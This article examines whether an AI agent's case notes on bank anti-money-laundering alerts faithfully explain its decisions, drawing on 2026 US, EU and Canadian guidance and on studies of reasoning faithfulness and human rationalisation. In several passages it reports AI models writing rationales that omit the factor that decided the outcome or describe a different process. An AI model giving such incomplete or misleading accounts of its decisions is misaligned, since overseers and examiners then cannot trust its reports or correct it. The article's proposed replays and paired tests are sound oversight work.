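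A bank could extend the design by letting verified facts determine more of the disposition. For the café owner, code could compare this year's deposits with takings from the same weeks last year and allow a closure on seasonal grounds only if both years showed a similar rise. The agent would find the records and point out anything unusual, but it could not close the alert just by writing a persuasive sentence about seasonal takings. This works only for facts that software can calculate, so a person would still have to judge whether a customer's story about an inheritance is believable.

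The agent's recommendation could still influence the reviewer. To measure this, the bank could give all reviewers the same evidence, show the recommendation to only some of them, and compare the two groups' decisions.

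## What model risk rules ask of a model's own explanations

No US rule specifically requires a bank to run these tests. Large banks already check their models through a process called model risk management, in which people examine a model's design, results and limits. If the café agent went through that process, the bank could treat its case notes either as output that needs checking or as evidence that the agent works as intended. Treating them as evidence would save a lot of work, so it matters whether the rules allow it.

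### The April 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance, which is attached in full to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on how that earlier guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin for the national banks it supervises, also withdrew a handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Of these documents, only the 2021 statement dealt specifically with anti-money-laundering systems, and no section of the new guidance replaces it.

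The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. First National Bank of Omaha has $34.6 billion, but its two agents fall outside the guidance because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies to only one of the automated components involved in the café owner's alert.

| Component | In scope? | Reason |
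|---|---|---|
| Rule that escalates every alert above 0.8 | Probably not | The definition of a model leaves out deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Upstream model that produced the score of 0.86 | Yes | It uses statistics to turn data into a quantitative estimate |
| Language model that writes the case note | No | The footnote excludes generative and agentic AI |

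Even for models in scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Another footnote adds that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk, which the law firm Davis Polk calls a backstop. The FDIC's summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), is worded slightly differently and states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

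The guidance excludes agents, but under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the right controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover.

### Applying the guidance to a case note

A bank could still use the guidance's principles to validate its agent. The agencies divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, and add a section on vendors' products. They did not write any of these with a model's explanations of its own decisions in mind, so what follows applies them by analogy.

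To check conceptual soundness, validators assess and document how the developers designed and built the model, including their assumptions, choice of data and tests. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical. This suggestion is the guidance's strongest support for treating a model's explanations as evidence. Feature attribution fits the phrase "interpretability measures" fairly well, but a rationale fits it badly because it is itself one of the outputs under examination. Before using rationales to measure how the agent decides, validators would need evidence from replays or similar tests that the rationales track its decisions.

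They could learn much about the agent's design without its notes. The instructions, the search rules and the list of fields it receives would show, for instance, that the agent can see both the earlier closure and the upstream score.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A lender can eventually see whether a borrower repaid, but a bank seldom learns whether a customer whose alert it closed was laundering money. The nearest substitute is to have people reinvestigate a random sample of closures without seeing the agent's notes. Counting closures as correct when the notes are convincing, though easier, would only compare one part of the agent's output with another.

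The agencies also write that when a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgement. An agent's disposition of an alert resembles an expert's judgement, so by the same reasoning a bank needs figures on how the agent's decisions turn out, however well the agent argues for them.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. Case notes are useful for this even if nobody trusts them as explanations. If an agent cites "seasonal takings" for the same share of its closed café alerts every month, the bank would have good reason to check whether its use of the phrase is related to the season. The pattern might be legitimate, since some cafés are busy in summer and others at Christmas. Steady notes are less informative, because an agent could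 close many more alerts after a vendor's update and still describe them in the same words.

The analogy is most awkward for vendors' products. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methodology private, but write that the principles still apply. A bank should understand the product's design, development data and performance, then monitor it and analyse its outcomes. A vendor's summary of hidden reasoning helps little with any of these tasks, because the bank can't compare the summary with the original. But the guidance lets outside parties carry out validation, so a bank could rely on a reviewer with access to the raw traces, if the vendor agreed. In September, the agencies also proposed new guidance on outside suppliers, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

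The clearest obstacle to accepting a model's own account is a principle the agencies call "effective challenge", which applies throughout the process. It means critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. An agent explaining its own decision is not independent of it, and a second copy of the same model auditing the explanation is not much more independent. The experts can examine the agent's account along with the other evidence, but it can't replace their analysis.

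Two further points in the guidance would support a strict approach to alert agents if the guidance covered them. The agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements riskier than other models. They also want banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share data, as happens when a fixed rule and a language model both use the same score.

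### The missing request for information

In the April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took the plan as a signal that formal guidance would follow. In June, when the request had not yet been issued, The Daily Record (2026) pointed out that such a request imposes no new rules and only helps agencies gather views before deciding whether to act.

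The request does not seem to have appeared. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which lists the agency's bulletins up to November 13, includes no such request. So it is not yet clear whether the agencies will ask banks about the explanations their AI agents write.

The OCC announced a guide for examiners on November 4 in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence, adopted from an executive order. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the guide sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. The OCC (2026) explains in the guide that it applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April principles apply to other systems. The guide therefore gives examiners a framework for asking about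 agents, which the OCC had left out of its guidance for banks less than seven months earlier.

The framework has 16 components, and several of them are relevant to case notes. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises most of them. Explainability is one of many factors a bank may use to classify a system's risk, along with its autonomy and whether its decisions are reversible. Some model risk principles "may be instructive", with adjustments for systems that give different answers on different runs or that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. In Huyut's study, Qwen's model cleared listed persons, a rare event of this kind that its very high average did not reveal.

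The OCC also lists testing separately from "documentation and auditability". This division makes sense for an agent's log, because keeping the log counts as documentation but doesn't establish whether the reasons in it are accurate, which requires a test.

Under the framework, a bank may base its controls on what an agent is allowed to do rather than on how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By that reasoning, an agent that closes alerts with no human review needs stricter controls than one that drafts notes for an analyst, even if both use the same language model.

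Examiners were already asking about AI before November. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise it in every routine examination and press banks on uses such as sanctions screening. So far the agencies have mainly been gathering facts and have not demanded particular practices.

### Room to experiment, or a gap

Lawyers and bankers disagree about what the exclusion of agents means. One view is that it gives banks room to experiment. The law firm Davis Polk writes that many people found the 2011 guidance too prescriptive, and another firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, calls the new version more flexible. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says the old guidance addressed the danger of using bad models, while the new one also recognises the danger of not using models. The piece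 attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology is changing, and warns banks not to conclude that they can do without governance.

The case for waiting to regulate explanations is fairly strong. An early rule might simply have required an explanation for every automated decision. Banks could have complied by producing fluent notes, and supervisors would then have given official standing to a kind of text that has repeatedly proved unreliable in experiments.

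American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns about agents by themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Some in the industry had also wanted more direction. Six months before the new guidance, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) said that the principles of the existing guidance should apply to AI and asked regulators to clarify how, though it opposed a comprehensive overhaul. The April footnote postponed that clarification for agents.

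Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a position between these, arguing that examiners already have some suitable tools. Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, thinks the approach to explanation itself has to change. He wants banks and regulators to focus on decisions and use what is unique about language models, according to *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*. Because a language model can answer questions about its decisions, banks could be tempted to apply his advice by asking the model to explain them. Replays also focus on decisions, but they don't depend on the model's answers.

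The guidance seems to have a gap on models' own explanations. It covers conventional scoring models, which don't write reasons for their scores, but the agencies excluded the systems that do.

### What still binds a bank

Money laundering law applies whatever tools a bank uses. Federal rules require a written compliance programme, reasonably designed to assure and monitor compliance, with internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. The agencies proposed changes to these requirements in April 2026. A bank must also report suspicious activity and keep the documents that support each report for five years. Under sanctions law, it can be liable for dealing with a listed person even if it didn't know who the customer was.

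None of these duties makes an agent's rationale evidence of how the agent decided. If the café owner was structuring his deposits and the bank had reason to suspect it, the note "consistent with seasonal takings" is no defence, even if it faithfully reports why the agent closed the alert. An unfaithful note breaks no reporting rule if the owner was honest and the closure was correct. When a bank files a report, the supporting documents must back up the suspicion, so this requirement concerns whether the report is grounded.

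Faithfulness matters more to the duty to have working controls. If the agent keeps repeating old closures and its notes don't show this, the bank's programme has a weakness that the bank can't see. Independent testing should find it, but only if the testers do more than read the notes. The quality of this testing is becoming more important at smaller banks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* explains that, under OCC procedures that took effect in February 2026 for banks with up to $30 billion in assets, examiners can rely more heavily on satisfactory independent testing. If the testers had only read a few hundred notes and found them reasonable, the examiner would in effect be relying on the notes' plausibility.

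US lending rules are stricter about reasons. A lender that rejects an application must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain how to get them. The official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Anti-money-laundering rules have no similar requirement for closed alerts, and the customer normally never learns about the alert.

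An examiner who did find unfaithful notes might also struggle to criticize the bank formally for them. In August, the OCC revised its policies on "matters requiring attention", the findings that a bank has to correct. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* says the revisions direct attention to issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law. Misleading notes would qualify more easily if the examiner could connect them to missed launderers or to unequal treatment of customers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October, because of the growing risks from AI, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticism.

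### Europe and Canada

The European Union has written human review and explanation into law. Article 76(5) of its anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, lets banks make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems, on three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer due diligence.
- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to start, refuse or maintain a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to raise or lower the level of due diligence.
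- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

The list in the second condition does not include closing an alert. If the bank closed the café owner's alert and changed nothing else, it could argue that the condition didn't apply. The condition would clearly apply if the bank ended his account or put him under closer scrutiny because of the alert. It would also apply to a sanctions alert on a new applicant, where the bank uses the disposition in deciding whether to accept them.

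The right to an explanation concerns the bank's decision, for which the bank is accountable. Passing on the agent's rationale might satisfy a customer who found it convincing, but if something else determined the decision, he would be challenging the wrong reason. For example, he could bring till receipts to prove that his takings were seasonal without addressing the score or the old alert that had actually counted against him. Article 76(5) doesn't set a test for the accuracy of explanations, but a right to challenge a decision is of little use if the stated reasons played no part in it.

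Human intervention raises a similar difficulty. The review is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's note can tell only whether the note is plausible. The reviewer also needs to check the evidence. The note isn't enough to check the condition on data either, because the agent might have used a web search without mentioning it. A complete log of tool calls would show the search.

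Canada's approach is closer to the American one in form but differs in scope. In September 2025, its banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and it covers models a bank buys as well as those it builds. An agent that decides alerts would normally fall under the guideline.

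The Canadian supervisor expects banks to match their controls to each model's risk, have each model reviewed independently of its developers, and monitor it in use. Reviewers would examine an agent's rationale as one of its results, but the rationale couldn't replace their review. From May 2027, a bank using the same agent in Toronto and New York will have to bring it under model risk management for the Canadian supervisor, while the American guidance will still exclude the agent unless the agencies change that guidance.

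## What the log can tell an examiner, compared with a human analyst's notes

No US rule specifies what an agent's rationale proves. An examiner reading the café owner's file has to decide how much to infer from the phrase "consistent with seasonal takings", which has at least three defensible readings.

### The note as a justification

On the first view, the note is a justification, and it is good enough if the recorded facts support the outcome. Appeal courts read judgments in much the same way, asking whether the stated reasons support the ruling rather than what first inclined the judge towards it. A bank's reporting duty also depends on what the bank knew or had reason to suspect, regardless of how its software reached the decision. If the café's takings really are seasonal and the policy accepts that explanation, closing the alert was right, and the agent did the owner no harm by copying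 an old decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a medical version of this argument. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training, then explain it with textbook medicine. The explanation would be unfaithful, but a doctor could still use it to check the diagnosis. The paper responds that such explanations invite too much trust and can hide systematic errors.

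In a bank, the agent also chooses which facts go into the note. Every fact in the note could be true and favour closing the alert, while the facts against closing it appear only in the file. The first view therefore works only if someone compares the disposition with the whole file, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

### The note as something other than an explanation

The second view is that a model's reasoning text is not an explanation and that nobody should file it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* sets two main conditions for the text to count as an explanation. The answer must depend on every step, and the text must include every critical factor. The steps should also be sound, but this requirement is less strict because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. If the café agent relied on the earlier closure and didn't mention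 it, the note fails the second condition, even if its figures are correct.

According to the paper, such failures are to be expected because a model processes many things in parallel, and a sequence of sentences can follow only one path through them. The paper cites a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found that the model used ordinary addition alongside something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

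The team had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers to see how often researchers rely on reasoning text anyway. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share in law and finance was 23%, but that was only three of 13 papers.

The paper accepts that the reasoning text is useful for communication and monitoring, but recommends publishing test results beside any claim that the text explains a decision. A bank that followed this advice could keep the agent's reasoning under a heading such as "model output" and use "explanation" only for text it had tested.

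Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short text leaves things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The criticism of the tests is fair, but it is of limited help to a bank, because an account that mentions the deposits and omits the old closure may be only incomplete and still leave out what the examiner needed to know.

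### The note as testimony

On the third view, the log is like a witness statement. It proves little by itself, but an investigator can use it to decide what to check, and it becomes stronger evidence if the checks confirm it. METR found that traces usually reveal a clue if the model needed to reason about it, which supports this view.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* distinguishes between kinds of failure in a model's written reasoning. It calls the text actively misleading when the model rationalises an answer it got from a hint, but still partly useful when the model writes down a mistake and silently corrects it. If the model takes a shortcut it doesn't mention, the paper calls the text "lossy, not false", and a reader can use it after validating it.

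Tests cost money, and they mostly show how often logs reflect the agent's decisions for a type of alert, rather than whether a particular log does. An untested log also looks exactly like a tested one, so a bank could easily call its logs testimony and never test them.

### Whether people report their own reasons any better

The best argument for the first view is that banks have always accepted notes from human analysts, who also rationalise their decisions. If nobody demands proof that an analyst's stated reasons were the real ones, it seems unfair to demand it of an agent.

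The classic evidence comes from experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice.

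In another experiment, which is closer to a case note, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight pairs of this kind, learning the words raised the frequency of the target answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent". That may well be true, but it doesn't account for the extra answers. Similarly, a café's takings may well be seasonal even if that isn't what led an analyst to a decision.

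Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe how they reach a judgement. They infer a likely cause from common beliefs about causes, and they are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Claude's textbook explanation of how it adds numbers looks rather similar.

A third study, by Nisbett and two colleagues, is relevant to how analysts describe the influence of earlier closures. Sixty students estimated how people would behave in several experiments, and some first learned how one participant had behaved. This information influenced some estimates heavily and others not at all, yet the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree each time. An examiner might learn equally little from an analyst's statement that the last disposition carried "some weight".

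These experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. The influence they planted may have been only one of several causes, so a participant who named another could have been right. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that the stocking study doesn't show that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy, because readers have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report.

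### Reasons for choices that people never made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) went further by changing the choice itself. The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even if every later sign of suspicion is counted.

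Independent raters found that people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness".

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of this may not be blindness. In the first of its two computer-based experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but could pick out 84% afterwards. The ten people who never objected later identified an average of 6.7 swaps out of eight. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

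The result was weaker with black-and-white faces, where people later identified only 43% of the swaps. Their pupils still widened at swapped pictures, whether or not they had objected.

If Grassi and colleagues are right, some people knowingly invent reasons because they have been asked for them and assume that supplying them is the task. These people are aware of what they are doing, which is reassuring about human self-knowledge. But the finding is rather worrying for case files, because an analyst who has to fill in a "rationale" box at the end of a shift is in a similar position.

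*Choice blindness in financial decision making* found the same effect in choices about investments and pensions, which are closer to compliance work than choices between faces. People's financial sophistication and the complexity of the decision helped predict whether they noticed the swap.

### Evidence from auditors and compliance staff

Auditors, like alert analysts, often decide first and document afterwards. *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998) reproduced an audit decision made in two stages. A senior auditor judges whether a client can stay in business and files the evidence, then a partner makes the final decision from that file. The seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognised, and the order in which they arranged the evidence affected the partners' decisions.

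Writing down reasons doesn't necessarily correct a bias. In *Justification and self-review*, inexperienced auditors' judgements of fraud risk depended on whether they found the client likeable. Having to justify their judgements did not remove this effect, but reviewing their own work did.

Evidence on anti-money-laundering staff is thinner and mostly self-reported. For *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2024), Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and polled 1,497, who could answer any of five questions. Of the 344 who answered a question about what most influenced the quality of their own decisions, 54% chose organisational policy and 8% chose personal factors. When asked why practitioners disagree about when to file a suspicious activity report, 16% of 250 respondents cited personal factors. The gap is consistent with people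 noticing bias more readily in colleagues than in themselves, but it may mean nothing, because the questions and the groups answering them differed.

Ogbeide and colleagues conclude from the interviews that staff rely heavily on their employer's framework, and that preconceptions and fear of repercussions affect their assessments. One interviewee described customer checks as satisfactory "when you have ticked all the boxes". Polls and interviews are the kind of evidence that Nisbett and Wilson taught psychologists to distrust.

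An expert's judgement is not a reliable standard for assessing an agent's either. *The anti money laundering risk assessment* found that both experts and novices were overconfident. Experts were slightly more overconfident than novices and were right slightly less often.

These studies make it hard to believe that human notes are reliably faithful, but none of them measured how often an analyst's note omits the factor that decided an alert. They therefore give no figure to compare with the results of hint tests on models.

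### Questioning a person and replaying a model

Even if people rationalise as much as models do, the two may still deserve different treatment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives three reasons for holding models to a higher standard, and they vary in strength:

- **People's accounts can face other evidence, such as official documents, while users often take a model's reasoning as it stands.** This is a complaint about practice. A bank can check an agent's note against the transactions as easily as an analyst's.
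- **People don't normally train to separate their thoughts from what they say, but developers can train a model, even by accident, to keep its real objectives out of its reasoning.** The contrast is less sharp in compliance, where quality reviewers teach analysts which phrases get a note approved.
- **Nobody may scan an analyst's brain to check a case note, but researchers may inspect a model's internal states.** This justifies asking more of models where inspection is possible. A bank that rents a model from a vendor can't do it.

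The usual argument for trusting human analysts more is that an examiner can question them, for example about why five deposits just under $10,000 seemed innocent and whether the old closure made a difference. Questions can reveal what someone noticed but kept quiet about, as Grassi and colleagues found after their experiment. They are much less useful for finding an influence the person never noticed. The stocking buyers, for example, denied that the stockings' position had affected their choice even when asked directly.

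People may also write differently when they expect questions. *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* (Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel, 2006) suggests that the way auditors' work is reviewed affects how they document it, which in turn affects the reviewer's judgement.

An examiner can ask an agent the same questions, but it will answer by generating new text from whatever records the bank gives it, not by recalling the original run. The agent also has no job to lose, and responsibility for the decision stays with the bank and with whoever approved closing the alert.

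It is easier to test what influenced a model's decision than an analyst's, because the bank can rerun an alert with and without the earlier closure as many times as it likes. The model keeps no memory of previous runs unless the bank supplies one, whereas an analyst who has seen the closure can't review the alert again as if they hadn't. To test analysts, the bank would have to give different versions of a file to different people, as Nisbett and Wilson did. It would then learn about analysts in general, but little about the one who closed the café alert.

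The agent's disadvantage is that a single bias can affect decisions across all the alerts. If 20 analysts share 10,000 alerts equally, and one of them follows old closures so readily that it changes 3% of his dispositions, the habit affects 15 alerts. A supervisor might notice that his closure rate differs from his colleagues'. If an agent with the same habit handles all the alerts, the habit affects 300, and there are no colleagues to compare the agent with. People can share a bias too, as the stocking buyers did, but 20 analysts are unlikely to share every bias to the same degree.

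A fault is easier to find and repair when an agent repeats it. A paired test on 2,000 alerts can reveal the pattern, and the bank can then rerun past closures to find those that need review. The bank has no comparable way to revisit everything a careless analyst decided.

### When a person signs the agent's note

Many banks will try to combine the two by having an analyst approve what the agent wrote. This gives the examiner someone to question, but it helps the customer only if the analyst would notice a wrong disposition even when the agent's note is persuasive.

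Apparently nobody has measured this for compliance alerts yet. The closest evidence is the experiment with fraud analysts, in which explanations of a model's score made the analysts more confident but didn't improve their decisions.

Research on auditors suggests why approval might become automatic. Audit firms often fill in this year's forms with last year's risk ratings. *Mitigating workpaper default effects that impair auditors risk assessment accuracy* explains that the old rating becomes a default, and people tend to stick with defaults. This does the most damage when a risk has changed. A finished rationale with an "approve" button is the same kind of default. Audit firms probably like reusing ratings because it makes files more uniform, which the bank in Omaha also liked about its agents' notes.

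A more balanced form may not solve the problem. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) gave auditors a case based on a real client that had suffered a fraud, and varied the memo they had to write. Auditors who listed the important positive and negative evidence for each component of the task thought the client's controls were more likely to prevent fraud than the other groups did, probably because most of the evidence was positive, so their lists were too. The format also affected the people who reviewed their work. Most facts about a café owner who launders money are also ordinary, so an agent that listed them all could make him look safe.

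Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in compliance work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. An analyst can't do that from the agent's note alone. The bank could show the analyst the evidence first and require a provisional disposition before revealing the agent's, so that the analyst has to decide independently.

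The bank should also test its reviewers, because an examiner would learn more from the results than from the reviewers' signatures. It could add closures it knows are wrong to their queues, some with the agent's note and some without. Suppose the agent wrongly closes 200 alerts a year, and reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors without a note but 40% with one. If real errors are about as hard to spot, the notes are causing reviewers to miss 40 more wrong closures a year.

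### Five questions about the café alert

"Is this log reliable?" is too broad a question for an examiner to answer, so it helps to split it into five narrower questions, each of which needs a different record or test.

| Examiner's question | What answers it | What the case note contributes |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent retrieve? | The tool-call log, checked against a separate log from the software that ran the tools | Almost nothing, since it may omit items the agent saw |
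| Are the stated facts true? | The bank's transaction and customer records | A list of claims to check |
| Do the facts justify the outcome? | A fresh review of the whole file against the policy, by someone who hasn't read the note | An argument to compare with the reviewer's |
| Did those facts cause the outcome? | Repeated replays with the stated facts changed, and with suspected influences removed | A hypothesis to test |
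| Does the agent treat like customers alike? | Paired tests on many alerts, with only the name or another irrelevant detail changed | Nothing, since it covers one customer |

For the café owner, the tool log might show that the agent retrieved this year's deposits, last year's deposits for the right account, and the earlier closure. The examiner would then know that the closure could have influenced the decision, and couldn't learn this from the note. The bank's records might also confirm the stated fact that deposits rose in the same weeks last year.

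The note falls short on the third question. A busy season explains why a café has $46,900 in cash, but not why all five deposits fell between $9,200 and $9,500, when daily takings vary and the reporting threshold is $10,000. There could be an innocent reason, such as an insurance limit on cash kept on the premises, but neither the agent nor the analyst who closed the first alert recorded one. The justification is inadequate even by the standard of the first view, and the examiner can see this without knowing how the model works.

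A weak reason in the log is enough to reopen the alert, but it doesn't show why the agent accepted that reason or whether it is accepting similar ones elsewhere. If the agent, in replays, nearly always closes this alert when the earlier closure is in the file and seldom does when it is removed, the examiner has good grounds to say that the earlier closure strongly influences the decision. The bank should then run the same comparison on other customers with closures on file.

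To answer the fifth question, the bank would need to run the name test on a separate set of alerts, because an agent that gives too much weight to old closures may do so equally for all customers. The bank could run the same test on human analysts, but it would need two groups, since an analyst who saw the same five deposits twice under different names would probably guess the purpose.
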